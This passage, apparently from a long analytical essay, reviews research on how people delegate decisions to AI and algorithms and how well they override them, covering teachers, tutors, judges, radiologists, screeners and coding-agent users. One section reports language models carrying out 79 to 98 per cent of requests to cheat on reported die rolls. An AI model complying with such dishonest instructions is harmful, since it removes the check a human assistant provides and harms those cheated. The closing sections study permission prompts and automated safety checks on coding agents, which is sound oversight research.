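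Of the people who reported the die rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When people wrote an explicit rule for the program, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a one, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they chose example data to train the program, about half asked for honest reports. A final group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

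The dial may have made dishonesty look somewhat more common than it was, because six of its seven settings counted as cheating, including the one next to full accuracy. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The most likely explanation is that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to state the lie explicitly.

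In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half delegated, whichever kind of program they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when they could cheat without giving explicit instructions. The chance to cheat discreetly changed what people asked the program to do, but there was no sign that it made them more likely to use one.

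The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for a human assistant and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't clearly ask the machine to cheat more than the human. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the human assistants refused and reported honestly, although they lost money by doing so. Three of the four language models carried out 98 per cent of such requests, and the fourth carried out 79 per cent. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

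A human assistant can refuse an order, which is a check on the person giving it. Delegating to a machine can remove that check even if the machine does its task perfectly. An admissions officer who wants to favour donors' children would have to ask a colleague to do it, and the colleague might object. If he can set a program to "maximize revenue", he may never need to mention the children.

### Thinking well of a machine that takes the decision away

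A moral decision can also be a burden when nobody gains from cheating. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could instead hand the choice to an AI or to another participant, but would then never learn the result. The researchers carried out the decision for one participant in ten.

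Among 800 participants in Karlsruhe, mostly students, 17 per cent delegated when they could delegate to an AI and 7 per cent when they could delegate to a person. In a larger study of 4,843 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 28 and 18 per cent. Most people kept the decision, but they were more willing to delegate it to a machine than to a person. Earlier studies of moral decisions found the reverse, known as algorithm aversion, and many of those studies asked people to judge hypothetical cases.

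In the first study, 44 per cent of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, which was the most common reason. Only 4 per cent of those who delegated to a person gave that reason. But the researchers had told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. It was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

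The second study tested whether people think better of an AI when it can relieve them of a real decision. The donation was hypothetical for half the participants. All participants then rated AI's ability to make such decisions, and moral decisions in general, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who could take over the decision | Average rating of AI, hypothetical donation | Average rating of AI, real donation |
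|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| An AI | 2.63 | 2.81 |

Real consequences raised the ratings only when people could delegate to the AI. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people convinced themselves the AI was better to justify avoiding responsibility. The pattern fits that explanation. It can't just reflect who already liked AI, because the researchers assigned the conditions at random. But the difference is small, less than a fifth of a point, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale.

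Delegating the real decision also saved effort, because people who kept it had to choose within 20 seconds, while people who kept the hypothetical decision never had to choose. The saved effort can't fully explain the results, because real consequences reduced delegation to another person from 21 to 16 per cent but increased delegation to the AI from 26 to 30 per cent.

If Hüholt and Szech are right, people may sometimes want to be rid of a decision first and then come to believe that the machine is good at it, rather than delegating because they notice that it decides better. Better information about the machine's accuracy wouldn't necessarily correct this, especially for decisions with no agreed right answer. Human oversight would also be weakest for the decisions where people most want it. An adviser who dreads deciding whether to expel a student has a motive to believe in the program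 that recommends expulsion, and so a motive not to examine its reasons closely.

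## Experiments with teachers and tutors who check AI judgements

Most people who accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles had no special training in the task, and nobody had asked them to check the chatbot's work. Teachers and tutors judge students' work for a living, so they might do better. But in two recent experiments they made mistakes that seem at first to be opposites. In one, teachers corrected an unfair mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it. In the other, tutors lost accuracy by rejecting the judgements of a model that was more accurate than they were.

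### One wrong mark, two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers across Greece to re-mark a piece of student work. Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given this mark, and the rest that an AI grading system had. In fact, the researchers had chosen the mark themselves, after checking that ChatGPT made similar mistakes.

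The mark was always wrong. For some teachers, the student had got four answers right, so the work deserved 8 and the mark was too harsh. For the others, the student had got only one right, so the work deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. A computer decided at random which label and which version each teacher saw. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers calculated what they call the grading fairness gap:

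gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

If the work deserves 8, a teacher who keeps the 5 has a gap of 3, and a teacher who gives 7 or 9 has a gap of 1.

In the harsh version, the average gap was about 1.39 when the mark supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 when it supposedly came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14 per cent of 1.39. Goulas and colleagues report 22 per cent because they use a regression estimate of 0.302 points. Even with random assignment, one group may by chance contain more generous markers, so the regression compares teachers in the same county and subject area and adjusts for factors such as age, education, experience and how generously they had marked an earlier exercise. Adjusting only for county and subject gives 0.264 points. The full estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.50, so the true increase could plausibly be from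 8 to 36 per cent.

This is a small effect on a ten-point scale. If every teacher gave a mark between 5 and 8, the average mark was about 6.6 when the original 5 came from a colleague and 6.4 when it came from an AI. The student deserved an 8 in both cases. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague left nearly half of the three-point error in place, although they could see from the list in front of them that four of the five answers were right.

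The averages don't show how many teachers corrected the mark. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half of them gave 8 and half left it at 5, or that all of them gave 6.5. Also, no group marked the work without seeing an earlier mark, so some of the gap may come from teachers' own ideas about marking, for example that one of the five answers should count for more than the others.

In the lenient version, the average gaps were 1.93 for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the label doesn't matter for lenient marks, because the confidence interval for the difference (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues analysed the two versions together and report that the label's effect differed significantly between them. But if we treat the two separate estimates as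 independent, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers registered their plan in advance. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the public part of that plan, describes two groups of 300 teachers, one for each label, and a measure of how close their marks come to the first grader's. For marks between 5 and the fair mark, this is the same measurement in reverse. But the public plan doesn't mention separate tests for harsh and lenient marks. A simple average of the harsh and lenient estimates is only about 0.1 points, which is well within the range of chance, so the harsh result would be more convincing if another experiment repeated it.

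### Deferring to a grader they rated lower

The AI label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). It was small and statistically unclear among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls it "counterintuitive and concerning" that the teachers most likely to promote AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. Her claim goes further than the data support, because a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another don't establish that the groups differ. She and her co-authors warn in the article that some of the confidence intervals overlap.

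Goulas and colleagues also tried to explain why the label mattered. After marking, teachers rated the first grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasons, on a scale from −5 to 5. In a mediation analysis, the researchers multiplied how much the AI label changed each rating by how strongly a higher rating went with a wider gap. In the harsh version, the product for ability was 0.218, or 73 per cent of the label's total effect. For responsibility it was 0.143, or nearly half. The two explanations overlap, so they add up to more than the whole effect.

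The researchers conclude that teachers let the AI's harsh mark stand because they thought the AI was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the product can be positive only if teachers who rated a grader as less able left more of its error in place, which is the opposite of deferring to competence. The gap between the two ratings was smaller in the harsh version, but only because teachers rated a harsh colleague lower than a lenient one, while their rating of the AI hardly changed.

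Teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague, yet they corrected less of its error when it marked too harshly. Perhaps they attributed a colleague's harshness to temperament and allowed for it, but took the AI's harshness for a strict reading of the rules. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Teachers also gave their ratings after marking, so they may have adjusted the ratings to fit the marks they had just given.

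Scepticism about AI in general evidently doesn't guarantee that a teacher will correct a particular AI mark. Although 48 per cent of these teachers used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, their average willingness to let it grade was −1.0 on the same scale, and their average view of whether that would be ethical was −1.3. A head teacher who heard these answers would probably expect them to check AI marks closely.

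Some teachers added comments, and about three quarters of those with reservations about AI grading gave ethical reasons, such as illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt whose family would marry the child off at 12 if the school held the child back a year. A teacher who raised a mark for such a reason would have a wide fairness gap even though she knew which answers were wrong, and whether that counts as an error depends on what marks are for.

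### Tutors and a model that judged better

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, gave tutors the narrower task of deciding whether a tutor's written response to a student was effective praise, meaning sincere, specific and directed at the student's effort. A plain "good job" wouldn't qualify. To establish the right answers, two senior tutors judged 216 responses, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched these answers 88 per cent of the time.

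The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. After a short lesson on effective praise, they judged 20 responses in each of five rounds. In one round they worked alone, and in the others they saw the AI's verdict, either by itself or with written reasoning, highlighted words or both. The researchers selected the responses so that the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and made sure its first five verdicts were right so that people wouldn't lose confidence in it immediately.

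| What people saw | Tutors correct | Online participants correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% | 76.2% |
| Verdict, reasoning and highlighting | 72.9% | 76.8% |

AI assistance improved accuracy overall, but neither group reached the 80 per cent that the AI would have scored alone. The tutors seem to have gained less from the assistance than the online participants did, though the difference in gains was not statistically clear.

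Without the AI, the tutors did no better than the online participants, so the study did not test whether real expertise can improve on a good machine's judgements. The tutors were 22 years old on average, while the online participants were 39. If the tutors trusted the AI less, the reason could be their training, their age or how they were recruited.

When the AI was wrong, tutors who saw only its verdict agreed with it 66 per cent of the time, and online participants did so 76 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues count all of this agreement as over-reliance. As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, that exaggerates the AI's influence, because each question had only two possible answers and people working alone gave the AI's wrong answer a little over half the time.

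### What the tutors' overrides cost

The accuracy formula from the models of a human check shows where the tutors lost ground. The AI's verdicts were advice, since the tutors gave their own answers, but the formula can treat every answer that differed from the AI's as an override. In the verdict-only round, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, so m is 0.8. The tutors followed 66 per cent of its wrong verdicts and so corrected the other 34 per cent, which makes c equal to 0.34. Their overall accuracy was 0.703, so

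0.703 = 0.8(1 − f) + 0.2 × 0.34.

Solving this gives an f of about 0.21, which means that the tutors overrode about 21 per cent of the AI's correct verdicts. To keep the AI's accuracy of 80 per cent, they could have overridden at most

f = (0.2 × 0.34) / 0.8 = 0.085,

or 8.5 per cent. These are calculations from group averages, but Chen and colleagues also measured the tutors' under-reliance directly and got 20.6 per cent, which agrees with the first result.

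The same calculation for both groups, with and without the AI's verdict, gives these numbers for every 100 responses:

| | AI's 20 errors that people got right | AI's 80 correct verdicts that people got wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 9.7 | 20.1 | 69.6 |
| Tutors, verdict only | 6.8 | 16.5 | 70.3 |
| Online participants, no AI | 9.3 | 17.8 | 71.4 |
| Online participants, verdict only | 4.9 | 10.7 | 74.2 |

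Seeing the AI's verdict moved both groups towards it, whether it was right or wrong. The online participants moved further, and their accuracy improved more because the AI was usually right. The tutors corrected more of the AI's errors than the online participants did, but also rejected more of its correct verdicts, so they relied on it less but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

The group averages don't show that every tutor should have deferred. The average tutor got 14 of 20 right in this round and the AI got 16, so some tutors probably matched it, by skill or luck. The limit of 8.5 per cent also assumes that tutors could have overridden fewer correct verdicts while still correcting 34 per cent of the wrong ones. If they had simply overridden the AI less often, they would probably have caught fewer errors too. But the experiment made the AI less accurate than it really was.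 At its original accuracy of 88 per cent, tutors who corrected the same share of errors could have overridden only about 4.5 per cent of correct verdicts without lowering overall accuracy.

The tutors might have done better by concentrating on the verdicts most likely to be wrong. In each round of 20, the AI called nine responses ineffective and was wrong about three of them. It called the other eleven effective and was wrong about one. A checker improves on the negative verdicts only if the share of wrong verdicts she corrects is more than twice the share of right verdicts she overturns. For the positive verdicts, that ratio has to be more than ten. The tutors' overall ratio was about 1.7, so even checking only the negative verdicts might not have helped unless they were better at judging those.

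Some of the tutors' mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements, because the right answers came from three people's judgements and the two senior tutors had not always agreed. In *Human or AI?* (2025), which compares teaching assistants' and AI scores for students' design work, teachers suggested training an AI to imitate each teacher's marking style. Teachers would probably override such a system less often, but it would also reproduce their mistakes.

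Neither written reasoning nor highlighting clearly improved the tutors' accuracy. With written reasoning, tutors accepted more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong. Compared with seeing the verdict alone, it reduced the share of correct verdicts they overrode from 21 to 16 per cent, but increased the share of wrong ones they followed from 66 to 75 per cent. Highlighting had no clear effect on either share. Tutors spent about six seconds on each response when they saw only the verdict, and ten to twelve when they also saw an explanation.

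### Why the two results don't conflict

Every mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so teachers were never wrong to want to change one. The experiment shows how fully teachers correct errors and how much that depends on who they think made the errors, but not how often they would wrongly change an AI's correct marks. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' study saw mostly correct AI verdicts, so they had many more chances to make a mistake by overriding the AI than by following it.

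The tutors followed about two thirds of the AI's wrong verdicts and overrode about a fifth of its right ones. An experiment that used only wrong verdicts or only right ones would have revealed just one of these mistakes.

The two experiments also made different comparisons. The Greek teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague, while the tutors deferred less to an AI than its accuracy warranted. The same person could do both, for example by giving too little weight to all outside opinions but slightly more to an AI's than to a colleague's.

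Monash Business School reports that the Greek study's researchers are developing a course to help teachers build the habit of pushing back on AI. In their experiment, pushing back was always right. The tutors, whose AI was right four times in five, already pushed back too often, and doing it more would have made their results worse. A useful course would have to teach people to recognise which AI judgements are wrong, and its designers should test it on correct judgements as well as planted errors.

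The same researchers have planned an experiment that could measure both. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, propose to have about 1,500 teachers mark several short pieces of work with no AI, with an AI's suggested mark, or with a suggested mark and a brief explanation. Some suggestions will be right and others wrong. The group without AI would also show how far teachers' unaided marks differ from the fair mark. The registration, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

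Two later registrations extend the work. In *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) plan to give teachers on an AI course suggested marks of varying strictness, to see how much the teachers rely on the suggestions. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) will test whether AI support changes how much a student's name affects the mark for identical work. If AI support reduces that bias, a teacher who defers to the AI could treat students more fairly than one who insists on her own judgement.

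### Checking AI drafts for real students

People who mark invented work in a short online survey don't have to answer to a student. Two trials have tested educators who checked AI drafts for real students, but neither measured how many of the AI's errors the educators missed.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in an American university economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For the first essay, half of the students received comments that the assistants had written unaided. The other half received comments from assistants who could see an AI's suggestion for each point in a detailed marking guide. The groups swapped for the second essay. The assistants could adopt, edit or dismiss each suggestion, and the software left the final comment box empty so that nothing went to a student unless an assistant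 chose to include it.

Students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote clearly better revisions, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile. But the two groups did about equally well on a test afterwards, so the better comments may not have taught the students more economics. If the college cares mainly about learning, it has less reason to prefer the AI-assisted comments.

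The improvement was greater when assistants adopted more of the AI's critical suggestions. The assistants might have done better to override the AI less, as the tutors judging praise would have. But they chose which suggestions to adopt, and may have adopted more when the suggestions were good. No students received the AI's comments unchecked, so Lu and colleagues can't tell whether the assistants' checking helped.

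*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports the second trial, in which a team from Google and the tutoring company Eedi worked with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Seventeen tutors supervised an AI that wrote messages to pupils who had made a mistake in mathematics. A tutor had to approve, edit or replace each message before the pupil saw it. The tutors sent 74.4 per cent of the AI's 3,617 messages unchanged.

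Pupils who worked with the supervised AI answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils who worked with a human tutor alone. The researchers estimated about a 94 per cent chance that the supervised AI was really better on this measure, with a plausible range from 1.4 percentage points worse to 12.4 percentage points better.

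The team reports only five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of all messages, but it found them in a later review of the 926 messages that tutors had edited or replaced. That review did not cover the 2,691 messages that tutors sent unchanged, so the figure is of little use in judging how well they checked. The AI may have made very few mistakes, or the tutors may have missed some. To find out, the researchers could have asked someone else to check a random sample of the messages that the tutors had approved.

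The tutors' changes also had little to do with accuracy. About 44 per cent adjusted the pace of the conversation, often because the AI kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. Another 20 per cent changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet a pupil she had helped before, which the AI couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions. Counting wrong answers would not measure any of these changes, although they may have kept some pupils working.

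When the researchers asked which feature was most useful, 82 per cent of the tutors chose the ability to support several pupils at once. This is a large benefit for a school that can't afford a tutor for every child, but it also leaves each tutor less time to check each message.

Teachers may be more willing to delegate when they have a clear standard to check against. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), the teachers who accepted AI marking and explained their conditions wanted to give the AI a marking standard. The economics assistants had such a standard and found the AI's mistakes easy to correct. But having a standard doesn't ensure that errors get corrected. The Greek teachers had a list of which answers were right and still left much of the error in place.

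Some of the interviewed teachers refused to let AI mark even a quiz with an answer key. They saw marking as their own work, or expected students to think that a teacher who used AI wasn't trying. A more accurate machine wouldn't change their minds, because students would still want to see that the teacher made an effort.

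## Studies of professionals who can override a machine

Researchers who ask a teacher to correct a wrong mark know the right one, but for decisions made at work the right answer is often unknown. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court, and a manager who rejects an applicant never learns how she would have done the job. Studies of such decisions involve experienced people and real consequences, but the researchers have to infer whether the professional or the machine was right.

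### Outcomes that nobody sees

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 70, and 14 of those 70 miss their court date. A program using the same files would also release 70 people, but not quite the same ones.

| What the judge did | What the program would do | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
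| Released | Release | 60 | 8 |
| Released | Jail | 10 | 6 |
| Jailed | Release | 10 | Unknown |
| Jailed | Jail | 20 | Unknown |

The program's choices would have led to 8 missed court dates, plus however many of the ten people in the third row would have missed theirs. If two of them would have, the program's total is 10, which is better than the judge's 14. If eight would have, its total is 16, which is worse. Nobody can know how many would have, because the judge jailed all ten. The decisions under study determine which outcomes researchers can observe, which is called the selective-labels problem.

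The judge may have jailed the ten defendants for something that isn't in their files, such as a remark about leaving town. If so, assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files makes the program look better than it is.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, avoided part of the problem by studying New York City, where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. The program can choose the ten riskiest to jail from the lenient judge's 80, whose behaviour after release is on record. The researchers can then compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. This method can only test the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge does. To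 estimate what would happen if the program released people whom judges had jailed, researchers still have to make assumptions about those people.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained their program on cases from 2008 to 2013, using only facts that judges had at the hearing, such as the charge and any earlier offences. In one simulation, its choices would have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. The paper counts missing a court date as a crime.

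These gains are hypothetical, since no judge in the study had the program's advice to follow or override. The program also had a simpler task than the judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, notes that the program chose only between release and detention, and did not decide whether to set bail or how much.

Judges may also have other aims. A judge who jails more people than the program would may think a missed court date is worse than a needless month in jail. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tried to separate such preferences from mistakes in 758,027 New York decisions. Courthouse News reports that he found at least 32 per cent of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maising expected utility, meaning that no way of weighing the two kinds of error, combined with accurate predictions, would explain them. The other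 judges may make mistakes too, but their decisions could also be those of someone who predicts well and has different priorities or extra information.

### Judges who override a score

To find out whether overrides help, researchers need judges who see a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the country to give judges one. The score recommends release or detention, and judges often overrode it in both directions.

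The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strictness alone would not make a judge look better or worse. They measured misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime. They could not observe misconduct by defendants who were detained, so they estimated it from differences between judges. For example, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 70 per cent might see misconduct from 12 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent might see it from 14 per cent. A straight line through those two points reaches 15 per cent at a release rate of 100 per cent, which is the estimated misconduct rate for an algorithm that releases everyone below that score.

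On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

The good judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on file. The two groups had similar experience and politics, though far fewer of the good judges had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the good judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of someone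 arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

The main threat to these results is that the last few defendants whom any judge would release may be much more dangerous than the trend line suggests, which would make the algorithm look better than it is. Angelova and colleagues got similar results from other methods, including one that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the rest. Their conclusion also depends on judges having no legitimate aim besides preventing misconduct. That is a fair assumption in this city, where the law excludes other aims, but it would be a poor one for most decisions a college makes about students.

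If the results hold, a court that banned overrides would reduce misconduct on average but would also lose the benefit of its best judges' overrides. Letting only those judges override would be better, but the court would first have to identify them. Their age, politics and confidence wouldn't help, and identifying them from outcomes would take a great many cases per judge.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

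Employers face the same gap in the evidence. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) compared managers with one another and, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary, found that those who often overrode the machine made worse hires overall.

Suppose two managers use the same test, and one nearly always hires the applicants it ranks highest while the other often picks someone lower down. If the second manager can see promise that the test misses, her recruits should do at least as well as the first manager's. If they do worse, her overrides are probably hurting the firm. This comparison uses only people who were hired, so it doesn't require guessing how rejected applicants would have done.

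Comparing two managers this way is fair only if they have similar applicants and similar jobs to fill. A manager in a town with few job-seekers may lose her top-ranked applicants to other employers and hire from further down the list. Her record would then show many apparent overrides and weak recruits even if she agreed with the test every time. An average also doesn't show whether a manager's overrides are all slightly bad or a mix of a few excellent ones and many poor ones. The result is a stronger reason to doubt managers who override a lot than to forbid overrides altogether.

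### Radiologists who half-listen

This difficulty is much smaller with X-rays, because researchers can show many doctors the same image and compare every reading with the same answer. Agarwal and colleagues ran such an experiment with more than 225 radiologists and an AI tool trained on roughly a quarter of a million X-rays. One of the researchers, Alex Moehring, described the results to Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, who would have improved by copying its answers. But on average, access to the AI made no difference to radiologists' accuracy.

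The radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's. They became more accurate when its predictions were confident, especially when it predicted with confidence that nothing was wrong. When its predictions were uncertain, the radiologists were less accurate than they had been without it.

Moehring gave two explanations. The radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight, which the researchers call AI neglect. They also double-counted evidence in the image that both they and the AI had used. To see how double counting can do harm, suppose a radiologist is assessing a patient from a group in which 10 per cent have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. She notices a faint shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a 40 per cent chance. The AI's estimate is also 40 per cent, based on the same shadow, so it adds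 no new evidence and she should stay at 40 per cent. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. When the AI is confident and right, double counting does less damage because it pushes her further towards the correct answer.

Moehring's other experiment, with fact-checkers, produced similar results for a different reason. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true, and did worse on such cases than the AI would have done alone. Most of the loss came from overconfidence in their own information. So the same under-reliance could need different remedies. Radiologists would need to learn what the tool can do, while fact-checkers would need to learn not to overrate their own knowledge.

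The main weakness of the radiology result is that it comes from an experiment. Radiologists who used one tool every day, and heard later which patients had pneumonia, might learn how far to trust it. Contextual information about the patient also seems to matter. According to Angelova and colleagues, the AI's predictions did make correct decisions more likely when the radiologists had that information too. The tool was a classifier that produced a probability, and Moehring said it was harder to judge whether people use generative AI well, because there is no comparable standard for how they should combine its answers with their own.

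### Screeners who caught a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence about overrides comes from a technical fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners on a child-protection hotline decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that used its records on the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the program had misread some records, often as zeros, so screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score.

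De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did on 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the program arrived. The screeners clearly used the program, because they still investigated about 45 per cent of calls overall, but the share investigated among cases with the highest correct scores rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

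The screeners also noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. After the visits, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, and for 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

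Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the families the program flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. That means they overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken flags, but also about 30 per cent of the correct ones. By the earlier accounting, their ratio of good to bad overrides would be only about 1.4, though that accounting doesn't quite fit here because a "correct" score is only the one the program was designed to give. A family can have a high score and still not need a visit, for example because an investigator has just been there.

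This is also the main threat to the study. De-Arteaga and colleagues could tell when a score differed from the intended one, but that didn't tell them which children were in danger. They had findings only for families that someone investigated, so selective labels are a problem here too, and opening a case is itself a person's judgement. The faults weren't part of a designed experiment, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

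De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success, though they couldn't test these explanations. The screeners could open the county's records and read the entries that the program had got wrong. They had also heard the call, which the program didn't take into account. And they had learned the job before the program existed, so they knew how to judge a family from the raw records. The program gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to look at the records.

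A miscalculated score is easier to improve on than a well-calculated one, because the screener has the right information and the program has the wrong information. She can beat it without being better at predicting. A judge who overrides a score that works as intended has to know something that improves on it, and in Angelova and colleagues' city only one in ten did. This is a good reason to keep people who can catch breakdowns, even where most of their everyday overrides do harm. Their training also matters, because nobody knows whether screeners hired after 2016, who have always had a score to look at, would have caught the same fault. If they wouldn't, the county could gradually lose this protection, in line with the argument's fourth premise.

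### What users let coding agents do

In the studies above, organisations bought a tool and told their staff how to use it. People who use AI systems for their own work can choose how much to delegate, and the companies that run those systems have records of these choices. Most of the published records come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in how its product looks, and it mostly used Claude to classify the data.

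Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default it asked for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all such approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the program more often once it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next stop.)

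Anthropic takes the two trends together to mean that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that they intervened only slightly more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. An interruption is evidence that the user was watching at that moment, but a user who didn't interrupt could have been watching carefully or could have stepped away.

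The rise with experience doesn't prove that individual users changed that much, because the heaviest users may have been keener to delegate from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the February report averaged about five a day. Other records also suggest that delegation was growing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through without approval, and that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also announces that, from August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans would by default use an automated check in place of human approval, so people could delegate more without deciding to.

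For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it, so they mostly delegated the detail. People who knew more about the task let the program do more at a time, about 12 actions per instruction compared with 5 for novices, and they succeeded more often. On the strictest measure, novices succeeded in 15 per cent of sessions and more knowledgeable users in roughly 30 per cent. This looks more like cognitive offloading than surrender. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

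### Whether the program decided better

None of this shows that users delegated because the program was better. Anthropic doesn't know whether anyone went on to use the code, and a session with no interruptions could have produced good code or an undiscovered fault. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That fits the argument's second premise, that people notice improvement and respond to it, but employees of the company that makes the product aren't typical users.

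Anthropic compared people with a machine on one narrow decision, whether to let a command run. Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, which isn't careless if nearly all the commands were safe. So the company paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

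The testers caught only six commands that the automated check had missed, while both missed 110. Adding a tired human to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. But every command in the comparison was dangerous, so it couldn't measure how often the automated check would have blocked something harmless. The Greek experiment, in which every mark was wrong, had the same limitation. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs. And users who rejected 3 per cent of permission requests rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they evidently do use judgement when a request seems worth reading.

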